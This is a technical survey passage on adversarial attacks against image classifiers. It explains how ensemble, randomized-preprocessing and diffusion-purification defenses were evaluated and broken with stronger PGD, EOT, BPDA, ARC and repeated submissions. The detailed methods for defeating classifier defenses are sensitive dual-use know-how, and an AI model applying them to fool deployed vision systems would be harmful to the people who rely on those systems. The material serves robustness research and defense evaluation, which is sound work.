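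### Training the members to disagree

If similar gradients make an ensemble easy to fool, an operator could try to train its members to differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing, but only about the wrong classes, because disagreement about the right class would have reduced accuracy.

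For each training picture, they took each member's ten scores, dropped the score of the correct class, and rescaled the other nine numbers into a vector of length 1. They defined the ensemble's diversity as the squared volume of the box that these vectors span:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\left(M^{\top}M\right).$$

M has one column per member, and ED is 1 if the columns are all perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. Training lowered the members' ordinary losses while raising the logarithm of ED and the entropy of the averaged scores, which measures how evenly the scores are spread. Without the entropy term, the best solution gives the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0, so the members' scores cannot differ.

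With three members and nine wrong classes, each member would ideally spread the score it doesn't give the right class over three wrong classes that no other member uses. A perturbation that pushes the members away from the right answer should then push them toward different wrong ones.

In the reported results, an ensemble of three small, standard ResNet-20 networks trained this way had 93.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 93.2% for an ordinary ensemble. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. Perturbations made for one member also fooled the others less often. But the training rewarded differences in the members' scores on unaltered pictures, and it did not directly stop one direction from raising every member's loss.

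In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10 each, where ε is the most a pixel value may change, so the attack could move a value by at most ε. PGD starts from a random point, and a value that began at the wrong edge of the allowed range could only get back to where it was in the original picture. As this arithmetic predicts, a nearly identical attack that started from the original picture did slightly better than PGD, and Tramèr and colleagues saw this as a warning sign.

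They took the published networks and improved the attack in stages, with the budget fixed at 0.01.

| Attack on the diverse ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as first reported, 10 small steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the pictures that were left | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

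The other attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble gets wrong and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Pang's group could not have used it, because it came out after their paper. PGD alone, run for long enough, removed most of the reported accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack an ordinary ensemble in the same way, so their result does not show whether diversity training helps at perturbation budgets below 0.01.

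Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles that sought variety by other means. In the first, each network learned a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the system chose the class whose list of answers matched best. Its designers had reported 57% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't be a correct measure of robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, and any single answer for that picture is right for only one class in ten. The designers' attack had failed because the code took logarithms of very small numbers and lost the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps and targeted each wrong class in turn, which brought accuracy at 0.031 below 5%.

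The other ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision, from full precision down to two bits. A vote count changes only in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the three networks' scores. The average is a poor match for the vote, because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps.

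### Gradients and sensitivity

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) describes several later methods that work on the members' gradients. GAL penalizes members whose loss gradients point the same way. TRS does this too, and also penalizes large gradients so that each member reacts less to small changes in its input. DVERGE trains each member to resist perturbations that exploit the other members' weaknesses.

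The formula from the linear illustration suggests that small ensembles have more to gain from less sensitive members than from more varied ones. Separating the gradients lowers c, while reducing sensitivity raises m, the distance to each model's boundary. With three members, the size of most ensembles in these experiments, going from identical to perpendicular gradients multiplies the size of the perturbation an attacker needs by √3, or about 1.7. Doubling m doubles the required perturbation whatever the angles are.

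The two goals also conflict. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) studied networks with a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. Lowering this constant made each network more robust on its own, but adversarial examples then transferred more often between members of an ensemble. To counter this, the dissertation proposes LOTOS, a training method that makes the matching layers of each pair of members respond most strongly to directions perpendicular to each other. In the formula, LOTOS is meant to keep the gain in m without the rise in c.

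A penalty on gradients is also limited because it usually applies at or near the training images. A perturbation of 8/255 moves an image some distance from there, through regions where the models' gradients may align again. An attacker who takes many small steps can follow any shared direction that appears along the way.

Deng and Mu also prove that, on pairs of similar inputs from different classes, two networks together make fewer mistakes on average than one. The proof covers simple networks without convolutions and assumes limits on how sharply the loss curves. It compares errors on a given set of inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the worst perturbation against each system. Their training method addresses such attacks more directly by generating adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, distributing them among the members for training, and giving extra weight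 to the member that does worst. Adding it to four existing ensemble defenses improved their results by up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Operators can also vary an ensemble's members by training each one on pictures transformed in a different way. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined a defense of this kind with 72 transformations. Some of these, such as shifts, flips and rotations, can be undone exactly, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on the transformed picture and then reverse the transformation to apply it to the original. PGD examples transferred between such members 59.7% of the time on average. An attack on a single member cut the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

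The DeepFool attack barely harmed the ensemble when Liao and colleagues aimed it at one member, but it cut accuracy to around 20% when they combined the perturbations from all the members. Members trained on irreversibly transformed pictures, such as compressed or filtered ones, kept the ensemble's accuracy at around 50% under PGD, and adding more of them made little difference. Liao and colleagues tested these members only with transferred perturbations, so a joint attack would leave accuracy at around 50% at most.

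### Choosing a member at random

An operator can also pick one member at random for each picture and use only that member's label. This takes no more computation than running a single network, and the attacker can't know which member will be picked. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that a random choice between two networks was about 15 percentage points more robust on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained network.

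In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the standard attack, an adaptation of PGD, was unsuitable for ensembles that pick one member at random to label each picture. Such an ensemble's accuracy on a picture is the chance of picking a member that labels it correctly, so the attacker wants to fool members with as much combined probability as possible. The standard attack raises the members' average loss instead. They proved that, for linear classifiers, each step of this attack is the same as a step against an "auxiliary" classifier, a blend of the members that the ensemble never uses.

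If two linear models have perpendicular boundaries, each at distance m from the picture, the formula above gives 1.41m as the smallest change that fools both. With changes limited to 1.2m, the averaged attack moves the picture diagonally, covers 0.85m toward each boundary, and fools neither model. Moving the full 1.2m toward one boundary would fool that model and cause an error half the time. Robustness measured with the averaged attack is therefore 100%, while the true figure is 50%.

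Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, treats the members one by one, starting with the one the system picks most often. For each member, it estimates the shortest way across that member's boundary, adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the step only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear models, they proved that ARC finds a successful perturbation within the budget whenever one exists and all the members label the picture correctly. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure with a new linear approximation each round, and the guarantee no longer holds.

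In ensembles built by Pinot's method, the first member gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains only on adversarial examples made against the first.

| Networks and data | ℓ∞ budget | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | Random choice of two, averaged PGD | Random choice of two, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
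| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, choosing a member at random did worse than using the first member alone in every test, so the operator's best policy was to use the first member every time. Giving the averaged attack ten random starts per picture made it slightly weaker, raising accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, because the extra starts found better solutions to an objective that did not match the attacker's goal.

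The loss is about as large as it would be if the second network were wrong on every attacked picture. The system picked the first network about 90% of the time, so in that case the ResNet-20 system would score 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%, which is very close to the 40.71% measured with ARC. The second network had learned to resist perturbations aimed at the first, but apparently had little resistance to perturbations aimed at itself.

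Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, which give the clearest evidence on transfer. Each network withstood about 87% of the perturbations made for the others, but none of those made for itself. If each perturbation fooled only one network, choosing among the three at random would give an accuracy of two thirds. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the averaged attack reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. ARC's perturbations therefore fooled about two and a half of the three networks on average, so low transfer did not prevent the networks from sharing errors on most pictures.

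Choosing a member at random has another drawback if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. Suppose a perturbation fools only one of three members and the system picks each with equal probability. The chance of at least one wrong label in five attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Fixing the choice for each picture would prevent this, but the attacker could then submit slightly different copies.

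### When independent errors would protect a vote

A recent theorem seems to suggest that ensembles could do much better. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the set of all models that do almost as well as the best one on the training data. Such a set can contain hundreds of thousands of models, many of which reach their answers in different ways, and an ensemble could draw on this variety.

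Take k models from the set, with k odd, and fix a rule that assigns a perturbation to every picture. Suppose that each model errs on a perturbed picture with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and that the models' errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

$$e^{-k\,D_{KL}\left(\frac12\,\|\,p\right)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{k}.$$

D_KL measures how far an error rate of p is from 50%. With p = 0.3 and 101 models, the bound on the majority vote's error rate is 0.015%. This is the same calculation as for the jury, applied to perturbed images.

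Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for models whose errors have pairwise correlations of at most ρ:

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{v}{v + \left(\frac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Here v is an upper bound on the variance of the fraction of models that misclassify an image. Adding models shrinks only the second term in the bracket, so v cannot fall below a limit set by the correlation ρ.

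With the same p and k but a correlation of 0.1, the upper bound on the vote's error is 36%, which is higher than the 30% error of a single model. Adding models without limit lowers it only to 34%. The actual error may be much smaller, but at this correlation the bound no longer guarantees that voting helps.

Independence is plausible when the perturbation was chosen without regard to the ensemble's members, for instance if it is random noise or comes from an attack on an unrelated model. Even then, a picture that is hard for one model may be hard for the others. A joint attack violates the assumption because the attacker chooses the perturbation to make the members err together. The theorem also requires p to be below one half, and this condition can fail as well. ARC fooled the average DVERGE network on about 85% of pictures.

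The paper does test a joint attack on decision trees, which classify by asking a short series of questions about the input. The test used 100 rows from each of six tabular datasets, such as credit and criminal-justice records. For up to ten trees, the attack searched every combination of the trees' decision regions for a change that would fool all of them. As it targeted more trees, the attack became weaker and the trees' accuracy rose. Decision trees offer the attacker no gradient, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of trees, so this result is weak evidence about networks that an attacker can differentiate.

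Hsu and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers that shared most of their layers but based their predictions on different concepts, such as an animal's visible traits. PGD at 8/255 greatly reduced the accuracy of whichever classifier it targeted, but the other nine did much better on the same images. An operator who noticed the attack could therefore switch to another model. However, they attacked only one classifier at a time, and the DVERGE networks had passed the same kind of test before ARC attacked them together.

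## Checks on altered, randomized or cleaned copies

An operator with only one classifier can run a second check by changing the image slightly and classifying the copy. Cropping, compression and added noise take almost no computation, and any of them may disrupt a fragile perturbation.

### Why a small alteration can undo a perturbation

A filter can replace each pixel value with the average of the 5 by 5 block around it. If a perturbation raises or lowers every value by 4/255 and the signs follow no pattern, the 25 changes in a block mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 0.8/255. The photograph blurs only a little, since neighboring pixels usually have similar values.

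Wang and colleagues, who measured transfer between architectures, also tested eight checks of this kind in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. A PGD attack on the bare network, with a budget of 4/255, fooled it on every picture. They then passed the same pictures through each check. The system erred on 31.4% of them after the 5 by 5 filter, 19.4% after heavy JPEG compression, and 6.0% after DiffPure, which cleans a picture with a diffusion model. With DiffPure, the system also erred on 4.8% of unperturbed pictures, so the attack had almost no effect after cleaning.

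*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10 with another cleaner, which makes 1,500 small, partly random changes that move the picture toward what a second network has learned to rate as natural. Without cleaning, PGD at 8/255 cut the classifier's accuracy to zero. Cleaning the same pictures raised it to 78.9%, not far below the 84.1% that the cleaner and classifier together reached on unaltered pictures.

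In both tests, the attacker crafted the pictures without accounting for the check. The check and the network together compute a different function from the network alone, so an example crafted against the network alone may not fool the two together. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of error it exploits. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, flips and crops undid most of the perturbations that relied on one network's quirks but few of the ordinary ones.

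An attacker who includes the filter in the search can choose changes that survive it. If all 25 values in a block move by 4/255 in the same direction, averaging does not shrink the change. When Wang's group ran PGD through the filter and the network together, it succeeded on every picture. Hill and colleagues' cleaner held up better, but an attack adapted to it still lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 54.9%.

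### Averaging over the random choices

A random crop or fresh noise looks harder to attack than a fixed filter, because the attacker can't know which copy the network will see. But the attacker can know how the operator generates the copies. Let θ stand for the random choice (the position of the crop, say, or the noise), t_θ(x) for the altered copy and f for the network's scores. The average score over all random choices is

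$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[f(t_\theta(x))\right].$$

Hill and colleagues point out that a network's average output over all possible random copies of an input is a deterministic classifier, even though each copy is random, and that an operator who averages enough copies is in effect using this classifier. It has a fixed set of errors, and an attacker can search for them as they would in a single network.

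That search is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. With PGD, each step becomes

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\left(f(t_{\theta_j}(x^{i})),\,y\right)\right)\right).$$

At each step, the attacker draws m random choices, computes the gradient through each of the m altered copies, and follows the average gradient, while Π keeps the picture within the budget as before. Each random choice is in effect a member of a very large ensemble, and the attacker looks for one perturbation that fools most of the members. Ten steps with five draws each take as much computation as fifty steps with one draw.

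Some checks have no useful gradient because they include a step such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers. Attackers commonly run such a step as usual but compute the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. This method, known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works well when the step changes the picture only slightly.

### Defenses with too little randomness

An attacker can sometimes defeat a randomized defense without expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the defense's random choices, although researchers long assumed that EOT was necessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that rotates each ImageNet picture by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. With 50 gradient computations, the attack fooled the classifier on every picture,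 whether it took ten steps that each averaged over five angles or 50 steps that each used a single random angle.

Ordinary attacks also broke five randomized defenses that other researchers had already broken using EOT with 10 to 1,000 draws per step. The ordinary attacks used one draw per step, with a smaller step size in three of the five cases, and succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of pictures. Against a defense that randomly rescales the picture, the ordinary attack succeeded with 200 gradient computations, while the EOT attack had used 30,000.

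Averaging over several random draws at each step adds little here because a long attack already averages across its steps. Each step uses a new draw, and over hundreds of steps the parts of the gradient that differ between draws cancel, while the parts common to all draws accumulate. EOT began to help only with much stronger randomness. When the defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of pictures. With the same amount of computation, 1,000 steps with one draw each produced it on 34.8%.

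### When a classifier learns to ignore the alteration

Stronger randomness has a cost for the operator too, because a network makes more mistakes on heavily altered copies of ordinary pictures. The usual remedy is to train it on altered copies until it labels them like the originals. Writing F(x) for the label the network gives to a picture, a network that has learned this perfectly satisfies

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every choice }\theta\text{ and every picture }x.$$

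A network is invariant to cropping or noise if those changes don't affect the label it gives a picture. If such a network labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, it also labels cropped or noisy copies of that picture as a gibbon, so comparing the labels doesn't reveal the error.

Gao and colleagues work out the trade-off between robustness and invariance for inputs that are single numbers. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at +1 and −1. The best classifier goes by the sign of the input, and the attacker can move each input by up to ε. Without a defense, the classifier labels a share Φ(1) of inputs correctly, or Φ(1−ε) under attack, where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal number falls below t.

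The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each input. The shift of 1 centers the negative class on the boundary, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong. Retraining on the altered inputs moves the boundary to 1, which corrects for the shift but not for the extra spread. A majority vote over many draws corrects for the spread too. As the number of draws grows, the vote approaches the sign of the original input, which is what the undefended classifier outputs.

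With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these figures:

| Stage | Right without attack | Right answers that survive the attack | Right under attack, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially right answers that survive the attack. By that measure the defense helps at first, but the benefit shrinks to nothing as the classifier becomes invariant. They prove that this decline is strict in their setting. The last column shows right answers under attack as a share of all inputs. By this measure, the defended classifier does worse than the undefended one at every stage until the vote restores its accuracy. The initial gain appears because the first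 measure leaves out mistakes that the defense causes without any attack.

The trade-off also appeared on photographs. BaRT, a defense that chains up to 25 random transformations, went unbroken for three years. Gao's group applied up to six of its transformations to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Training on transformed photographs brought accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. When the defense added Gaussian noise instead, training on noisy photographs also made attacks much easier, though the defense still gave some protection.

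The argument that the check is useless depends on the definition of invariance, which covers every picture, including adversarial ones. Training only shows the network altered copies of ordinary photographs, so it enforces invariance only on those photographs. A network could label every copy of a panda photograph "panda", label an attacked version "gibbon", and still label most altered copies of the attacked version "panda". High accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't rule this out, and DiffPure did almost exactly this with ordinary PGD examples. Gao and colleagues allow for such defenses when they suggest that future ones should vary their answers only on adversarial inputs. The averaged classifier in such a defense may still have errors of its own within the budget, and EOT is the way to look for them.

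*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, describes one setting where random alterations do make attacks harder. When an attacker lacks the network's weights and can send only a few queries, the noisy answers slow the search for an adversarial example.

### One success among many tries

Altering copies at random, like choosing an ensemble member at random, gives attackers a new chance of success each time they submit the same picture. In the 2023 paper *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues called this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, independently each time, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability p^N. With p = 0.95 and N = 20, that is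 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so an attacker who submits the same picture 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives a picture the same answer every time. If it gets 95% of pictures right on the first submission, it still gets 95% right on every one of 20 submissions. The random classifier in the example is equally accurate on the first submission, but it classifies only 36% of pictures correctly all 20 times. Lucas and colleagues found this gap with randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and compared votes over fresh noise with votes that always used the same noise. With repeated submissions, the fresh-noise version did worse at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defense's designers used.

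Real defenses usually fall between these extremes, because some pictures are much less stable than others. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) submitted each CIFAR-10 picture to DiffPure ten times. Without any attack, 91.0% of the answers were right, but only 76.6% of pictures got ten right answers. If every picture had been equally unstable, only about 39% (0.91¹⁰) would have, so the mistakes are concentrated on a minority of pictures. After an attack at 8/255, 46.3% of the pictures got the right label on some tries and a wrong one on others.

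An operator can turn the same arithmetic against the attacker by taking a majority vote over several copies before answering. With 21 independent copies, each right with probability 0.95, the majority is wrong about once in a billion times. The attacker now has to fool more than half of the copies instead of any one of them. As with an ensemble, voting stops helping once a perturbation fools most of the copies. With very many copies the vote settles on one answer, so resubmitting no longer helps. Hill and colleagues found many pictures whose label still varied with about 10 copies but was consistently right with about 150. (Votes over noisy copies can also yield certificates.)

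If a defense's strength came from its random draws, fixing them should remove it. Lucas and colleagues tested this by resetting the random seed, the number that determines all later "random" numbers, before each prediction. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust from about five copies upward. For a purifier of the kind that Hill's group used, the two versions were nearly identical. DiffPure scored 67% with one seed and 83% when it alternated between two, and with three it matched the published version's 88%.

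Lucas's group concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its denoising, not its randomness. However, the high scores suggest that the attack, taken from AutoAttack, was weak, since 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy of about 90% on unaltered pictures.

### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by removing added noise from pictures, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, uses the same process to purify a classifier's input. It adds noise to the incoming picture, removes the noise step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, it typically adds noise for the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step process. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the added noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, five times the usual perturbation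 limit of 8/255. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoising should restore the rest of the picture.

Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell steadily as they added more noise.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification by denoising moved attacked pictures farther from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the original was 1.08 after the PGD attack and 3.64 after purification. The purified picture still shows the same object, but the model has redrawn many of its details, and these vary with the random draw.

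With the random draws held fixed, pictures spread around an original at an average distance of 1.00 from their center came out of the purifier at an average distance of 0.24. A typical perturbation therefore loses about three quarters of its length before it reaches the classifier. Robustness closely tracks this shrinkage. When the number of noise steps rose from 10 to 150, the share of their length that perturbations kept fell from 55% to 20%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%.

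### Eight estimates for one defense

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 16.8% to 70.64%. The early estimates were too high partly because they relied on inaccurate gradients. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie's group used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward instead of storing every step. This method is sensitive to numerical error. Lee and Kim replaced it with ordinary gradients through a shortened denoising process. With PGD and EOT, this lowered the accuracy they measured from 74.38% to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by storing some steps and recomputing the rest. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found further faults in earlier code, including rounding differences between the time steps used for denoising and those used for the gradient.

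Testers also disagree on what counts as an error when answers vary from try to try. Some classify the final picture once. Wang, Fu and colleagues count an error if any of ten purifications of a picture leads to a wrong label, and Kassis and colleagues use both this rule and a majority vote of ten. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and Yuezhang and Wei give the attacker the exact random numbers the defense will use.

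| Source | Rule for the random draws | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One fresh draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | One fresh draw | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | One fresh draw | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten draws | 39.45% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | Attacker knows the draws | 23.7% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | No error in ten draws | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | No error in ten draws | 17.19% |
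| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Attacker knows the draws | 16.8% |

The tests used different classifiers and only a few hundred pictures each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. An attacker can't know noise the operator hasn't drawn yet, so the figures near 46% apply when the attacker can submit only once. If the attacker can resubmit freely, the relevant figure is closer to 20%.

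Yuezhang and Wei nevertheless regard the figure for known draws as the true robustness, and treat the rest as gradient masking, in which randomness hides errors from the attack without removing them. They found that perturbations computed for two different sets of random draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, and that the EOT perturbation had a cosine of 0.17 with the best one for a given draw. EOT has trouble here because each draw behaves almost like a separate network. In the linear illustration for ensembles, though, a cosine of 0.08 means that a perturbation at most 3.5 times as long as one for a single draw fools the network on every draw.

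The drop to 23.7% seems to conflict with the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with one seed. The weak attack probably explains part of the difference, and which random numbers they fixed may explain another part. They reset the seed for the noise that DiffPure adds at the start and described the denoising as deterministic, but standard denoising adds fresh noise at every step. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, such a purifier loses most of its robustness only when the attacker knows the random numbers used in both stages.

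Researchers also disagree about whether averaging gradients is the right attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that some purifications need one perturbation and some another, so the average helps with neither. They prove that this can happen when the two best perturbations are far enough apart, and their attack instead targets the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can fool. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, it did little better than plain averaging, cutting accuracy to 38.28% instead of 39.45%, a difference of three pictures. Under the stricter rule, it cut accuracy to 10.16%, against 17.19% for plain averaging. They attribute such gaps to noise, although this one amounts to 18 of the 256 pictures. On a related purifier, GDMP, plain averaging was clearly stronger under the majority vote.

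Adding a purifier to a classifier that is already robust can make it less robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network with 60.0% robust accuracy. Under their attacks, the combination's accuracy averaged between 51.8% and 53.7% per try, and only about 35% of pictures were classified correctly on all ten tries. The purifier alters pictures in ways the network never saw in training, and its randomness gives the attacker repeated chances.

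Purifiers are also weak against changes that are smooth instead of small. Kassis and colleagues built perturbations that vary gradually across neighboring pixels. Instead of capping the change to each pixel, they limited the perturbations with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. Like the uniform blocks that pass through the averaging filter, smooth changes survive noise and denoising. Even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. These figures aren't comparable to those for an 8/255 budget, because the attacker could change individual pixels by more.

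MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, generates a new picture from noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. Kassis's group found that the original test had missed the gradient through the guidance, because computing it takes second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default. With the gradient restored, accuracy at 8/255 was 25.78% when 128 copies were put to a vote, and all 128 copies were classified correctly for only 2.73% of pictures.

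### One perturbation for many purifiers

In the study that put eight checks in front of one ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret would stop an attacker. They built the perturbations on a surrogate, a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using 40 steps of PGD with five random draws per step and a budget of 4/255. They then submitted the same images to all eight systems.

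The perturbations fooled the systems on 80.4% of pictures on average, including the ResNet-50 with no purifier, and on 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone. The rates ranged from 58.0% for ContrastDiff, a diffusion purifier, to 96.2% for Gaussian filtering. For DiffPure the rate was 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for PGD on the bare network. The purifiers also cause errors on 2% to 13% of unaltered pictures, so a small part of these rates may not be due to the attack.

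Perturbations transferred much better from strong cleaning to weak than the other way around. Those built on the 5 by 5 averaging filter always worked against that filter but worked against DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures. A perturbation that survives denoising must also be able to pass through a simple filter, whereas one built to pass a filter can still rely on details that the diffusion model redraws. The parts of a picture that stayed sensitive to small changes after cleaning were also similar across purifiers.

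All of these systems use the same ResNet-50 classifier, which gives the attacker a large advantage. At the same budget, the group's PGD perturbations for one ordinary network fooled other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since the perturbations built on the averaging filter mostly failed against the diffusion purifiers. That shows the purifier matters too, but the experiment never changed the classifier, so it didn't measure how much protection a different purifier and a different network would give together.

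## Giving the same viewer more time

An operator can also let the classifier work on the same picture for longer, without cropping it, cleaning it or adding noise between checks. People benefit from a longer look partly because they use a first guess about the object to choose where to look next.

For a machine, the benefit depends on what the extra steps have to work with. Suppose the first stage of a system, g, turns a picture x into an internal description g(x), and a later stage, h, works only from that description. If an altered panda x′ and a real photograph z of a gibbon get the same description, then

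$$h(g(x')) = h(g(z))$$

for every h, so no amount of work in the later stage can tell them apart. In practice the two descriptions will differ a little, and traces of the panda may survive. Otherwise the extra time has to go into a different computation on the picture itself, or into information that the first stage lacked.

### People with and without a time limit

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people altered photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds, to cut short further processing. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once, each behind a layer that imitated the blurring of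 the human eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and enough to notice on the screen.

As a control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and texture, but flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

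Elsayed's group also showed pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an airplane altered toward "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. More than half the time, people picked the class the alteration targeted. The bias was reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones. Comparing quick and slow answers doesn't test viewing time, though, because everyone saw the pictures equally briefly and people tend to answer faster when they feel sure.

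The 2018 study reports that its typical pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time to look, but did not test this in a controlled experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues ran such an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, at the same budget of 32. With no time limit, people mislabeled 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. This 4.6-point gap is near the low end of the range for brief viewing, so a longer look did not clearly remove the effect. The researchers suspect that perturbations this large simply hide useful parts of the picture.

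Their main experiments used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 out of 255, and left the pictures on the screen until people answered. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered toward a different class, and chose the one that looked more like a given class, for example which of two omelets looked more like a cat. At a budget of 2, they chose the intended picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over the four budgets, the human bias was 5 to 7 percentage points.

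This kind of bias is much weaker than an error. Nobody mistook the omelet for a cat, and when people classified single altered pictures, they made few mistakes even at a perturbation budget of 16. The perturbations that reverse a network's answer bias people only slightly, and the effect shows up only when people can't answer from the visible content.

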